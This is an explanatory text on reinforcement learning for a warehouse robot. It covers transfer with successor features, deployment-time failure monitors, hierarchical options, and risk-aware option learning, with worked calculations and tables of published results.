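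The approach also requires a correct reward on the levels that reveal the fault and some way of producing those levels. If the generator never places the packing station in the south, a search limited to its levels will never find the fault. *CoinRun* (2023) describes another approach, in which an agent keeps learning in the new levels without any information about the reward there. A person who can read the policy may also notice the fault, as with the grid-world agent whose decision tree had no rule for finding its goal.

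### When only the reward changes

If the building and the robot stay the same and only the reward changes, the agent can predict how well its old policies will do. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the reward at each step is a weighted sum of features:

r = φ · w = φ₁w₁ + φ₂w₂ + …

The features φ describe what happened, for example how many items the robot delivered and how many it damaged. The weights w describe how much each of these is worth. Let Q(s, a) be the expected return from taking action a in state s and then following a stored policy. Then

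Q(s, a) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]
= E[φ₀ · w + γφ₁ · w + γ²φ₂ · w + …]
= E[φ₀ + γφ₁ + γ²φ₂ + …] · w
= ψ(s, a) · w

where the subscripts in these lines count time steps. The weights don't change during the episode, so they can be taken outside the average. What remains, ψ, is the expected discounted total of each feature, and its entries are the successor features. They depend on the policy and the dynamics but not on the weights. The agent can learn them with ordinary reinforcement learning methods, because they obey a Bellman equation in which the features take the place of the reward:

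ψ(s, a) = E[φ + γψ(s′, a′)]

When the weights change, the agent only has to multiply the stored totals by the new weights.

Suppose the robot has two stored policies. Over a shift, the fast one is expected to make 8 deliveries and damage 5 items, and the careful one is expected to make 5 deliveries and damage 1 item. We ignore discounting.

| Weights (delivery, damage) | Fast policy, totals (8, 5) | Careful policy, totals (5, 1) |
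|---|---|---|
| (1, −0.2), for books | 8 − 0.2 × 5 = 7 | 5 − 0.2 × 1 = 4.8 |
| (1, −2), for glass | 8 − 2 × 5 = −2 | 5 − 2 × 1 = 3 |

The robot should drive fast when it carries books and carefully when it carries glass. Driving fast and driving carefully are equally good policies when the penalty for each damaged item is 0.75. The robot can work this out without practice carrying glass.

It can do better still by choosing between the policies at every step. In generalised policy improvement, the agent calculates the value of each action under every stored policy and takes the action with the highest value found:

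π(s) = argmaxₐ maxᵢ Qᵢ(s, a)

Suppose the robot spends part of its shift in an open hall and part in a crowded loading bay, and that its driving in one doesn't affect the other. In the hall, the fast policy has totals of (4, 0) and the careful one (2, 0). In the bay, the totals are (4, 5) and (3, 1). With the weights for glass, the combined policy drives fast in the hall and carefully in the bay. Its totals are (7, 1), worth 5, compared with 3 for the careful policy, the better of the two stored policies.

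Barreto and colleagues prove that, from every state, the combined policy is at least as good as the best stored policy for the new reward. If the estimated values can be wrong by up to ε, the guarantee weakens by

2ε / (1 − γ)

If the estimates are off by up to 0.1, the combined policy could be worse than the best stored one by up to 2 when γ = 0.9 and by up to 20 when γ = 0.99. Small errors can therefore cancel the benefit of the guarantee in long tasks.

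The guarantee compares the combined policy only with the stored ones, not with the best possible policy. If the new reward is for work that neither policy does, such as sorting returned items, combining them may not help much. The features must also include whatever the new reward depends on. If the owner starts to care about noise and nobody recorded it, the stored totals can't show which policy is quieter. *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2019) shows that some performance guarantee is still possible when the reward isn't an exact weighted sum of the features.

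A change in dynamics is a more serious problem. On a slippery floor, the fast policy might damage 9 items instead of 5, so its stored totals would be wrong for any weights. *Adaptive Successor Features for Transfer Reinforcement Learning* (Garces Aparicio, 2025) adapts the method to such changes, with test tasks such as balancing poles of different lengths. The totals are also averages, so they can hide rare disasters. Risk-aware successor features are designed to correct this.

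### Detecting failures during use

Engineers can't anticipate every change, so a robot in use also needs a way to detect that it is failing. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) describes a monitor called Sentinel, which combines two detectors. The robots in these experiments learned by imitating people, not by reinforcement learning, but they also faced unfamiliar conditions.

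The first detector looks for erratic behaviour. Each time the policy runs, it plans a short sequence of actions, and the robot carries out only the first few before planning again. Consecutive plans therefore overlap. If the robot plans 16 moves and carries out 8, the last 8 moves of the old plan cover the same period as the first 8 of the new one. The detector works as follows:

1. Sample many possible plans from the policy at each planning step.
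2. Measure how much the distribution of the overlapping actions has changed since the previous step.
3. Add up these changes over the episode.
4. Raise an alarm when the total passes a threshold.

The detector compares distributions of plans because two individual plans can differ for harmless reasons. For example, a robot that could pass an obstacle on either side might sample a left turn in one plan and a right turn in the next. The threshold is set so that about 95% of successful runs under normal conditions stay below it.

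A robot can also fail without being erratic, for example by smoothly putting an item on the wrong shelf. The second detector uses a vision-language model, an AI model that processes both images and text, to assess whether the robot is making progress, based on a video of the robot and a description of the task.

The simulated task in the table was to close a box with two robots, and the real one was to push a chair under a table.

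| Task and detector | Failures detected | Successful runs without a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Box, erratic behaviour | 99% | 94% |
| Box, video | 77% | 91% |
| Box, both | 100% | 87% |
| Chair, erratic behaviour | 80% | 90% |
| Chair, video | 90% | 100% |
| Chair, both | 100% | 90% |

Using both detectors catches more failures but also adds their false alarms together. In simulated tests where the robot mostly failed by making no progress, the first detector alone caught 44% of failures, and both together caught 93%. The video results come from 2024-era models such as GPT-4o, so newer models may do better.

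Agia also tested detectors that raise an alarm when the camera images look unlike those from earlier successful runs. The policy still succeeded in 41% of runs with boxes of unfamiliar sizes, but the detectors raised a false alarm in every one of those successful runs. They correctly detected the distribution shift, but not whether it would make the policy fail.

The chair test included only ten failures. Detecting all ten is compatible with missing up to 26% of failures in general. The false-alarm rate is uncertain too. Agia proves an upper limit on it, but only for successful runs under the same conditions as those used to set the threshold. Only ten successful runs were used to set the threshold for the chair. Even if the threshold were the highest of their ten scores, another run of the same kind would have a one in eleven chance of causing a false alarm. There is no similar guarantee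 that the monitor will detect a failure.

False alarms become more of a problem as the robot fails less often. In the box test, a third of all runs failed, so about 79% of the combined monitor's alarms were real. If the same monitor were used on 100 robots, each doing one run a day and failing once in 1,000 runs, it would raise about 13 false alarms a day and detect one real failure every ten days, so the staff would probably start to ignore it.

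The monitor is also too slow to prevent a collision. It took almost ten seconds on average to detect a failure with the chair, and the video model needed about 14 seconds to answer a query. Agia designed the monitor to detect failures as they happen, not to predict them, so a robot near people would still need something faster, such as a safety filter. The first detector works only for policies that plan several actions ahead and choose them partly at random. Many reinforcement learning policies choose one action at a time, so engineers would have to adapt the detector for them.

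### Learning between deployments

An alarm can stop the robot, but it doesn't repair the policy. Engineers can repair it by treating deployment as a repeated cycle instead of the last step of a project. While the robot works, it may learn a little, such as how slippery the current floor is. After a season, the engineers analyse its records offline, design a new version of the policy, install it, and start collecting records again.

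In the warehouse, the analysis might show that most alarms came from one aisle where sunlight falls on the floor. The engineers could add sunlit aisles to the simulator, retrain the policy and test it there before the next installation. For policies trained on human demonstrations, Agia describes a method that estimates how much each demonstration contributed to the policy's later successes and failures, so that engineers can remove those that made the policy worse.

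The records show only what happened under the policy that was in use. If the robot always avoided the loading bay, a year of records would contain no evidence about how a new version would behave there. The engineers could let the robot vary its actions slightly so that they can compare more actions in the next analysis, but the robot would perform somewhat worse for now, and varying its actions in the loading bay may be too dangerous.

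Each new version needs its own test record, so a short cycle also limits how reliable the company can claim any version is. With a new version every three months, the record from 100 robots working one shift a day could at best support a claim of fewer than one failure in 3,000 shifts. A longer cycle would allow a stronger claim, but the robots would spend more time using a policy designed for conditions that may already have changed.

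## What do temporally extended actions contribute?

A trip across the warehouse may take the robot 120 movements, but its owner would describe it in about six stages, such as "leave the storeroom" and "cross the hall". An agent can learn to choose between such stages directly, which could make long tasks easier to learn. A plan with six stages also seems to have fewer points where it can fail than one with 120 movements.

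### Options

Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, gave the standard definition of a temporally extended action, which they called an option. It has three parts:

- The initiation set I contains the states in which the option may start.
- The internal policy π chooses an action in each state while the option is running.
- The termination condition β(s) is the probability that the option stops when it arrives in state s.

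For the option "dock with the charger", the initiation set I could contain every state in which the robot can see the charger. The internal policy steers the robot towards the charger, and β is 1 if the robot has docked or lost sight of the charger, and 0 otherwise. An ordinary action is an option that always lasts one step. A time limit requires a slightly broader definition, in which stopping can also depend on what has happened since the option began.

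A higher-level policy selects an option that can start in the current state, and selects another when that option ends. The option's internal policy responds to each new state, so it can steer around a box in the way rather than follow a fixed list of movements.

Suppose option o starts in state s, runs for k steps and stops in state s′. Its value is

Q(s, o) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ₋₁ + γᵏV(s′)]

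where V(s′) is the value of the best option available in s′. If k is 1, this is the usual Bellman equation. The factor γᵏ discounts whatever comes after the option by the time the option took.

Suppose the robot is in a storeroom with two doors and earns a reward of 1 on the step that brings it to the packing station. With γ = 0.9, a journey of n steps has a discounted return of 0.9ⁿ⁻¹. The way to the east door is sometimes crowded.

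| Option | Steps to door | Steps from door to station | Value at door | Value of option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North door | 4 | 10 | 0.387 | 0.9⁴ × 0.387 = 0.254 |
| East door, clear | 8 | 3 | 0.810 | 0.9⁸ × 0.810 = 0.349 |
| East door, crowded | 20 | 3 | 0.810 | 0.9²⁰ × 0.810 = 0.098 |

If the way is crowded half the time and the robot can't tell in advance, the east door is worth (0.349 + 0.098) / 2 = 0.224, so the robot should go north. The robot has to average the discounted values. Discounting by the average duration of 14 steps would give 0.185, which is too low.

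Sutton and colleagues showed how options can speed up planning in a simulated grid of four rooms, where each room had two options, each leading to one of its doorways. Their planning method updated the value of every cell in each round. Correct values spread outwards from the goal by one cell per round with single moves, but by one room per round with the doorway options. With these options, the method had found the best plan after two rounds.

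The goal in that test was itself a doorway. When the researchers put the goal in the middle of a room, the agent could not reach it reliably with the doorway options alone and needed single moves as well. They also warn that extra options can slow planning, since the agent has more choices to evaluate.

### Leaving an option early

Suppose the robot has set off for the east door and after four steps sees a crowd ahead. Reaching that door will take another 16 steps, and continuing is worth 0.150. The north door is four steps from where the robot now stands, so switching is worth 0.254, but a robot that must finish every option will continue to the east door.

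Sutton and colleagues proved that interrupting an option whenever another choice has a higher value never lowers an agent's expected return, provided the values are exact. If the agent switches once and then follows its original policy without further interruptions, its expected return is at least as high as if it had continued the option, by the definition of the values. The same argument applies to each later switch.

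In the example, interruption raises the value of setting off for the east door from 0.224 to 0.258. This is slightly more than the north door's 0.254, so a robot that can interrupt its actions should try the east door first.

Another test of interruption used a navigation task with seven landmarks, where each option led straight to one landmark. An agent that completed every option took 600 steps to reach the goal. An agent that could interrupt options cut the corners and took 474 steps, compared with 425 for the best possible route.

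The guarantee no longer holds when the values are only estimates. If two doors have nearly equal values, small errors could make the robot turn back repeatedly and reach neither. The theorem also covers only the average return, so a switch that raises the average could make a rare disaster more likely.

### How agents find options

A designer can hand-pick subgoals, such as doorways, and give the agent a separate reward for reaching each one. The agent then learns an internal policy for each subgoal by ordinary reinforcement learning.

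Software can also look for subgoals. Many methods search for bottleneck states, which connect otherwise separate regions. A doorway is probably a useful subgoal if the robot passes through it in 95% of its successful trips but only 30% of its failed ones. A spot next to the starting point appears in every trip, so it doesn't help distinguish success from failure. However, learning a policy for each subgoal can take a lot of resources, in the worst case as many as solving the whole task.

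*The Option-Critic Architecture* (Bacon, Harb and Precup, 2016) removed the need for subgoals by training the options' internal policies and termination conditions together, using only the task reward. The designer still has to choose the number of options.

The update for an internal policy resembles an ordinary policy gradient, and the return it uses includes all rewards received after the option ends. A policy trained only to reach a doorway may arrive too fast or at a bad angle for the next stage, and the option-critic update would penalize this.

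The update for the termination condition comes from the value of arriving in s′ while option o is running. The option stops with probability β and otherwise continues, so this value is

U = (1 − β)Q(s′, o) + βV(s′) = Q(s′, o) − βA(s′, o), where A(s′, o) = Q(s′, o) − V(s′).

A small increase in β therefore changes U by −A times that increase. In the crowded corridor, A is 0.150 − 0.254 = −0.104, so training makes the option more likely to stop there. Where A is positive, training makes the option less likely to stop.

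Bacon and colleagues tested the method in the four rooms. After 1,000 episodes they moved the goal, and the agent with options recovered faster than two agents that used only single moves. It had learned options that ended mostly near doorways, although nobody had told it that doorways mattered. Later work building on this method includes *Temporally Extended Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026), which applies options to neural networks that use only some of their parts for each input.

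### Options that last too short or too long a time

Learned options often shrink to a single step. *Learnings Options End-to-End for Continuous Action Tasks* (2017) explains that single actions are enough to solve any MDP optimally, so options trained only for return tend to disappear. The termination update also tends to shorten options. If the agent always chooses the best option, the state's value V equals the highest option value, so an option's advantage A can never be positive, and training can raise the probability of stopping but never lower it.

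In the opposite failure, one option runs for the whole task. The higher-level policy then has no further choices to make, so the agent is an ordinary policy with an unused extra layer.

To prevent options from becoming too short, Harb, Bacon and colleagues (2017), in *When Waiting is not an Option*, charge the agent a deliberation cost η each time it switches. If an option continues with probability κ at every step, its average cost per step is

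(1 − γκ)η

With η = 0.02 and γ = 0.99, the penalty per step is 0.02 for an option that always stops after one step and about 0.0012 for one that continues with probability 0.95.

The cost replaces A with A + η in the termination update, so an option continues unless another is better by more than η. This also stops the agent from switching because of small errors in its estimates. But too high a cost can make options last too long. If η were greater than 0.104, the robot would learn to stay in the crowded corridor.

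Harb and colleagues tried nine cost settings on four Atari games, varying the size of the cost and whether the agent also considered the cost of later switches. The last column shows published scores for A3C, a standard algorithm without options. Those scores come from different starting positions and may not be directly comparable.

| Game | Options, no cost | Options, nine cost settings | A3C, no options |
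|---|---|---|---|
| Amidar | 512 | 285 to 880 | 284 |
| Asterix | 1,950 | 700 to 8,700 | 6,723 |
| Breakout | 395 | 182 to 430 | 552 |
| Hero | 2,625 | 0 to 20,100 | 28,766 |

Without the cost, the probability of stopping rose quickly to 100%. The best setting improved the score in every game, but a poor one could make it much worse, and A3C still scored higher in Breakout and Hero. The right cost depends on the size of the rewards, so a designer has to find it by experiment for each task.

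### Why hierarchy helps

A hierarchical agent chooses between options, or between subgoals for a lower-level policy. The overview *Discovering Temporal Structure* describes five possible benefits, which the table applies to the warehouse robot.

| Benefit | In the warehouse |
|---|---|
| Exploration | The robot commits to reaching the next room instead of wandering near the start |
| Credit assignment | A late delivery results from one of six choices, not one of 120 |
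| Planning | The robot compares routes door by door |
| Transfer | An option for opening doors is useful in another building |
| Interpretability | A supervisor reads "cross the hall" instead of a list of wheel speeds |

The overview also warns that finding a good set of options can take more data and computation than solving the task without them. The effort is more likely to be worthwhile if the agent will reuse the options in many tasks or can extract them from existing data.

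*Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?* (Nachum, Tang and colleagues, 2019) tested which of the supposed benefits were real. Its results are now mainly of historical interest, but the experimental design is still instructive. In four tasks, a simulated four-legged robot had to cross a maze or push blocks. In the best hierarchical method, a higher-level policy chose a target position every ten steps and a lower-level policy moved the legs to reach it. Agents without a hierarchy made almost no progress.

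The researchers then trained an ordinary agent alongside the hierarchical one. This "shadow" agent chose every leg movement itself, but 30% of its training data came from the hierarchical agent's experience. As long as it learned from the total reward over several steps, it performed about as well as the hierarchical agent in three tasks and slightly worse in the fourth. The hierarchy therefore helped mainly by finding useful experience.

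Results from two simpler exploration methods supported this conclusion. One alternated between an agent pursuing the task and another heading for random positions. The other trained five ordinary agents and switched between them at random, keeping each in control for several steps. Each method matched the hierarchical agents in three of the four tasks.

If better exploration is the main benefit, a company could train with a hierarchy and deploy a non-hierarchical policy, as with the shadow agent. But Nachum and colleagues studied only fixed-length options and didn't test transfer, so we can't tell from their results whether options would help a robot adapt to a new building.

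### Options inside a sequence model

More recent evidence suggests that temporal abstraction can also help with credit assignment. In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025) looked for options inside sequence models, the family of neural networks that includes language models. They trained small models from scratch to predict the next action of agents that visited coloured locations in a particular order. Some agents moved on a grid, and others controlled a simulated four-legged robot. The training data included no rewards or subgoal labels.

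In the grid world, a linear probe could decode an agent's current subgoal from the model's internal activations. The model predicted only one action at a time, but it had learned to represent subgoals that lasted many steps.

The researchers then froze the model and trained a second network to steer it by changing its activations. At each step, this controller mixes its previous instruction zₜ₋₁ with a newly proposed one, z̃ₜ:

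zₜ = βₜz̃ₜ + (1 − βₜ)zₜ₋₁

βₜ works like a termination condition, since the old instruction continues when βₜ is near 0 and a new one takes over when it is near 1. Even without a penalty for switching, the controller kept each instruction for many steps and switched almost exactly when the subgoal changed.

Finally, they gave the agents longer tasks with the subgoals in new orders, and a single reward for completing the whole sequence. An agent that sampled one action at a time had about a one-in-a-million chance of succeeding, so ordinary reinforcement learning had almost nothing to learn from. Their method chose a new instruction only when the controller switched. It reached a high success rate, while all the methods they compared it with failed to learn within a million episodes.

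One of the failed methods used the same kind of controller but forced it to choose a new instruction at every step. It also started with a high success rate, so it could find rewards, but it didn't improve enough to solve the tasks. Kobayashi and colleagues attribute the difference to credit assignment, since an agent that makes fewer decisions can more easily work out which ones led to the reward. This explanation goes further than Nachum and colleagues' conclusion, although the tasks and algorithms were different.

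The study also produced options that lasted too long. When the researchers trained the model and the controller together instead of freezing the model, the controller usually switched only once, at the start. Agents trained this way almost never succeeded on the new tasks.

The researchers caution that their controlled experiments used tasks built from clear subgoals, and that a real warehouse job may not divide so neatly.

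### Does dividing a task make it more reliable?

Suppose each of the robot's 120 movements succeeds with probability 99.9%, and a single error ruins the trip. The trip then succeeds with probability

0.999¹²⁰ ≈ 89%

If the robot uses six options that each succeed with probability 99%, the result is

0.99⁶ ≈ 94%

The apparent drop in the failure rate from 11% to 6% with options comes entirely from the assumption that each option is 99% reliable. An option made of 20 of the original movements succeeds with probability 0.999²⁰, or 98.0%, so six of them all succeed 89% of the time, the same as without options. For each option to be 99% reliable, either the individual movements must improve to 99.95%, or the option must correct some of its own errors.

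An option can correct errors if it has a clear end point. The robot can check whether it has reached the door and try again if it hasn't. The table shows the effect of allowing one retry, assuming the retry is as likely to succeed as the first attempt.

| Failed attempts the robot detects and can retry | Success of one option | Success of the trip |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.0% | 89% |
| Half | 99.0% | 94% |
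| 90% | 99.8% | 99% |

So the robot has to recover from about half of its failed attempts to achieve the assumed gain. Some failures, such as dropping a glass, allow no second attempt. An ordinary policy may also recover from errors, because it responds to each new state and can return to its route. The 89% figure could therefore be too pessimistic for it, and a fair comparison would have to measure both approaches.

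Options also make it possible to test parts of a task separately. Let pᵢ be the failure rate of option i. The trip succeeds with probability

S = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₆)

If engineers test each option n times, the probability of no failures is Sⁿ, the same as for n complete trips. By the calculation behind the rule of three, 299 clean trials of each option therefore support the same claim as 299 clean trips, that the trip failure rate is below 1%. Both methods require the same total number of movements, so testing the options separately saves nothing on a single route.

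Testing each option separately saves a lot of testing when the robot reuses the options. Six options can run in 720 different orders, and the same 1% bound applies to every order that is physically possible. If one option fails its test, engineers know which one to repair and need to repeat only its trials. They lose this advantage if they retrain all the options together, as option-critic does, because every option may then have changed.

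The calculation assumes that failures are independent and that engineers test the option from the states in which it will actually start. If they always test "cross the hall" from the centre of the doorway, but the previous option often leaves the robot at the edge, the test record doesn't apply.

### Slow reactions and failed handovers

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026) notes that, in the standard scheme, a selected option keeps control until its termination condition is met. If an option lasts four seconds and a problem arises at a random moment, the higher-level policy can't respond for two seconds on average. A robot moving at 1.5 metres per second travels three metres in that time. The option's internal policy may still brake for a person, if it has learned to, but it can't choose a different route.

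An option's internal policy can also be too limited for the situation. *Discovering Temporal Structure* gives the example of a ready-made door-opening skill that fails when a door is stuck and needs an unusual push and jiggle. An agent that chose each movement itself might find the solution. Checking at every step whether to interrupt the option would make a robot more responsive, but it would take more computation and helps only if a better option exists. A safety filter can protect people whichever option is running.

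Another problem is that one option may stop in a state where the next can't start. If the robot reaches the charging area facing a shelf, it can't see the charger, so it can't begin to dock. In Sutton and colleagues' definition of a sequence of two options, the agent skips the second option if the first ends outside the second's initiation set. Bacon and colleagues assume that every option is available in every state. This removes the formal problem, but an option allowed to start in a state won't necessarily work there.

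Failed handovers can cancel the gain from better options. If each of the six options succeeds 99% of the time but each of the five handovers fails 2% of the time, the trip succeeds with probability

0.99⁶ × 0.98⁵ ≈ 85%

That is worse than the original 89%. Engineers can reduce the risk by making each option stop only in states where the next one can start, and by testing the handovers as well as the options. They can also add an option that is available everywhere, such as stopping safely and calling a person.

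## Can the requirements be met together?

An option for stopping safely helps only if the agent uses it at the right time. An agent that maximises its average return may not use it, because stopping slightly reduces the reward on every shift and prevents a collision on very few. Combining options with a risk-averse objective could fix this, but meeting one requirement can make another harder to meet. For example, a risk-averse policy can be harder to interpret than one that ignores risk.

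Much of the experimental work on such combinations dates from 2018 to 2021. Its scores are outdated, but its objectives are still worth understanding because the same problems arise in newer methods.

### Options that avoid surprises

The option-critic method trains options for average return alone. Jain, Khetarpal and Precup (2018), in *Safe Option-Critic*, added a penalty for unpredictable outcomes. They measure unpredictability with the temporal-difference (TD) error, the gap between what the agent predicted and what it then observed:

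δ = r + γU(s′, o) − Q(s, o, a)

Q is the predicted return from taking action a in state s while option o is running, and U is the value of arriving in the next state with that option. If the predictions are right on average, δ averages zero, so the average of δ² is its variance. The new objective subtracts a multiple c of this variance from the expected return:

J = E[Q(s₀, o₀) − cδ₀²]

where the subscript 0 marks the first state, option and error of the episode.

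Training needs the derivative of J with respect to the option's parameters θ. The average of δ² is a sum over actions, each weighted by its probability π, so the product rule gives two terms:

∂E[δ²]/∂θ = Σₐ (∂π/∂θ) δ² + Σₐ π · 2δ · ∂δ/∂θ

In the paper's derivation, a change in θ shifts the prediction and the observed outcome by the same amount, so ∂δ/∂θ is zero and the second term disappears. This leaves the ordinary option-critic update, except that Q − cδ² replaces Q as the value of each action in the first state. The rule for when an option stops doesn't change.

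The first test used a grid of four rooms with a patch of slippery cells. Entering a slippery cell gave a random reward between −15 and 15, which averages zero, the same as an ordinary cell. An agent that maximizes only average reward has no reason to avoid the patch. The slippery cells' reward has a variance of 30²/12 = 75, so at the best setting of the penalty weight, c = 0.05, each step onto the patch carries a penalty of 3.75. Over 200 training runs, agents with the penalty had less variable returns and entered the slippery cells less often.

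The penalty covers only the start of an episode. In the grid, the agent started each episode in a random cell, so the penalty could apply to almost any cell. But a warehouse robot that starts every shift at its charger would mostly learn to avoid surprises near the charger. Jain and colleagues suggest extending the penalty to the whole episode.

*Safe option-critic* (Jain, Khetarpal and Precup, 2021), the journal version, also tests the method in a puddle world, which has continuous positions instead of cells. It reports that the method reduced the variance of returns and improved performance where rewards were naturally variable.

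They also trained agents with four options on three Atari games. The table shows the average score over 100 games, with the standard deviation in brackets.

| Penalty c | Ms. Pac-Man | Amidar | Q*bert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,285 (757) | 761 (204) | 16,881 (6,107) |
| 0.05 | 2,481 (909) | 569 (159) | 17,642 (3,347) |
| 0.10 | 2,711 (599) | 925 (212) | 14,490 (5,962) |
| 0.15 | 2,056 (468) | 781 (169) | 1,478 (962) |
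| 0.25 | 2,290 (855) | 459 (108) | 298 (134) |

The best penalty raised the average score by 19% in Ms. Pac-Man, 22% in Amidar and 5% in Q*bert. But a setting that helped in one game could hurt in another, and the largest penalty ruined the agent's performance in Q*bert. The penalty also didn't reliably reduce the spread of scores, which was wider in Ms. Pac-Man at c = 0.05 than without a penalty. The standard deviations measure variation between episodes, not between training runs, so part of the difference between rows may be due to the random seed.

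Like any variance penalty, this one penalizes better-than-expected outcomes as heavily as worse-than-expected ones. The paper mentions the bonus items in the corners as one source of variability in Ms. Pac-Man. TD errors are also large early in training, when predictions are poor, so a strong penalty at that stage discourages exploration. Jain and colleagues suggest starting with no penalty and raising it gradually, much as Greenberg and colleagues gradually lowered α in their CVaR method.

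### Options for an uncertain simulator

Hiraoka, Imagawa and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Robust Options by Conditional Value at Risk Optimization*, were concerned with a different risk, that the simulator is wrong. Their method, OC3, draws the simulator's physical parameters, such as friction or the mass of a robot's torso, from a distribution that represents the engineers' beliefs. It then solves

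maximise E[G] subject to CVaR(10%) of G ≥ limit

where both the average and the CVaR cover the random parameters as well as ordinary chance. The worst 10% can therefore include unlucky episodes in a normal simulator and typical episodes in a slippery one.

They tested OC3 on three simulated robots, with two kinds of parameter distribution each, and compared it with three other ways of training options. One maximised the average return, one optimised for the worst parameters, and one trained only on the worst 10% of episodes. To make the constraint demanding, they set the limit to the best CVaR any of the three achieved. OC3 met it in 213 of 216 training runs. It also had a higher average return than both pessimistic methods.

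One of the robots, a one-legged hopper, had to get past a block. When trained for average performance, it ran with its torso bent forward, which made the jump easy on a normal floor but caused it to slip and fall on a rare slippery one. When trained with OC3, it kept its torso upright and, on the slippery floor, stopped in front of the block without falling. For a real robot, stopping is probably a better way to fail than falling, as long as someone is available to help it.

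The two methods can differ on what counts as risky. Suppose the warehouse robot trains in a simulator with a dry floor and always earns 12. Every outcome matches its prediction, so its TD error is zero and Safe Option-Critic applies no penalty. If the engineers believe there is a 10% chance that the real floor is slippery, and that the robot would then earn −8, the 10% CVaR is −8. An unexpected bonus, by contrast, increases the TD penalty but leaves the CVaR unchanged, provided the worst episodes stay the same.

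| | Safe Option-Critic | OC3 |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as risk | Any surprise, good or bad | A low return |
| Over what period | One prediction at the start of the episode | The whole episode |
| In which environment | The one used for training | All those the engineers consider possible |

OC3 better suits an owner who fears collisions, but it needs a believable distribution of parameters, which may be hard to obtain.

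### Taking caution to a new task

Successor features store only expected totals, such as deliveries and damaged items, which can hide rare disasters. Gimelfarb, Sanner and colleagues (2021), in *Risk-Aware Transfer in Reinforcement Learning using Successor Features*, extended the method to the entropic measure. For a small risk parameter β, this measure is close to the average minus β/2 times the variance, so the score of an action under a stored policy is

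score ≈ ψ · w − (β/2) wᵀΣw

As before, ψ contains the expected totals and w the new reward weights. The added term, Σ, is the covariance matrix, which records how much each total varies and how the totals vary together. To store it, the agent needs three more numbers for every action in every state with two features, and 55 more with ten.

Suppose the warehouse robot gets a new job in which a damaged item subtracts half as much reward as a delivery adds, so the weights are (1, −0.5). On average, the fast policy still makes 8 deliveries and damages 5 items, and the careful one makes 5 deliveries and damages 1 item. Cleaning up takes time, so the fast policy tends to make fewer deliveries in shifts with more damage.

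| | Fast policy | Careful policy |
|---|---|---|
| Average return | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| Variance of deliveries | 1 | 0.5 |
| Variance of damaged items | 9 | 1 |
| Covariance of the two | −2 | 0 |
| Variance of return | 5.25 | 0.75 |
| Score at β = 0.6 | 3.9 | 4.3 |

The careful policy has the higher score even though the fast one has the higher average. If the robot ignored the covariance, it would underestimate the fast policy's variance, score that policy at 4.5 and choose it.

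The agent can again combine its stored policies by taking the action with the highest score under any of them at each step. Gimelfarb and colleagues prove that the combined policy's entropic score is at most 2nε below the best stored policy's, where n is the number of decisions left and ε is the largest error in the scores. If the scores are exact, the combined policy therefore scores at least as high as the best stored policy.

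Combining cautious stored policies can still produce an unsafe policy. In a small grid with two kinds of trap, the researchers combined two policies that were both optimal for a risk-averse agent on their original tasks. On a new task, the combined policy took a risky route when actions were compared by average return, but found the best risk-averse route when they were compared by the entropic score.

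The guarantee is weakest for rare disasters, because ε includes the error from replacing the entropic measure with an average and a variance. Policy B, which collides in 2% of episodes, has an average of 10 and a variance of 196. At β = 0.1, its approximate score is 10 − 0.05 × 196 = 0.2, but its exact entropic score is −49, so the error is large enough to make the guarantee almost uninformative.

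In the main grid experiment, agents faced 128 tasks in a row, each with new rewards for collecting objects. Some cells contained traps that occasionally went off and ended the episode. The risk-aware agent collected less reward than one using ordinary successor features. However, its failures became rarer from task to task, while the other agent's became slightly more common. The risk-aware agent collected far more reward than two agents that reused old policies without successor features.

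The researchers then trained a simulated robot arm on four target positions and tested it on eight others. Zones around some of the targets, mostly test targets, carried random penalties. The risk-aware arm failed much less often, usually by hovering as close to the target as it could without entering a penalty zone. Hovering counts as success only if the job doesn't require touching the target. The researchers left out the covariances between features in this experiment to keep the calculation manageable.

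Gimelfarb and colleagues expect CVaR to be difficult to add because it depends on percentiles. An average and a covariance matrix don't determine CVaR. For example, Policy C, which occasionally earns a large bonus, has the same average and variance as Policy B, but its 5% CVaR is 8, while Policy B's is −28.

### Caution that depends on the past

An optimal policy for static CVaR depends on the reward collected so far, which makes its behaviour harder to follow. In *Near-Minimax-Optimal Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with CVaR* (2023), for example, the agent tracks a budget that starts at a target return and shrinks by each reward received.

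Consider again the choice between a job that earns 2 for certain and one that earns 0 or 5 with equal probability. If the robot still needs 4 points, both leave an average shortfall of 2. The best rule switches there and is short enough to print:

```
if points still needed are below 4:   take the certain job
else:                                 take the gamble
```

The rule is readable, but a supervisor on the warehouse floor can't see how many points the robot still needs. Two robots at the same shelf with the same battery charge may act differently because they need different numbers of points. Showing the number of points needed on a screen would help.

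Discounting makes the behaviour stranger, because the agent must divide its remaining target by γ after each step. If the robot needs 3.8 points and waits one step with γ = 0.9, it then needs about 4.2. Before the wait it would have taken the certain job, but now it gambles, although nothing in the warehouse has changed.

The same issue affects options. OC3 adds a running total of past costs to the state, and the choice of option, the actions within it and the decision to end it can all depend on this total. An option such as "cross the hall" might then be slow in one shift and fast in another. Engineers would have to test each option with many different totals, which reduces the benefit of testing options separately.

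A designer who wants a readable policy could use the entropic measure without discounting instead. As Gimelfarb and colleagues note, an optimal policy for it needs only the current state and the time step. But the designer then has to choose β, which is harder to explain to an owner than "the worst 5% of shifts".

### Safe parts and an unsafe whole

Jain and colleagues assume that each option takes care of its own safety. That isn't enough if every option may use the same risk allowance. If the limit for a shift is a 1% chance of a collision, and engineers apply the same limit to each of six independent options, the chance of a collision during the shift can reach

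1 − 0.99⁶ ≈ 5.9%

CVaR has the same problem. Suppose each option earns 2, or −100 if it leads to a collision, which happens 1% of the time. Each option then has a 5% CVaR of −18.4, which meets a limit of −20, but the 5% CVaR of all six together is about −93. The separate values add up to about −110. This sum does not understate the risk, because CVaR is a coherent measure, so engineers should compare it with the limit for the shift.

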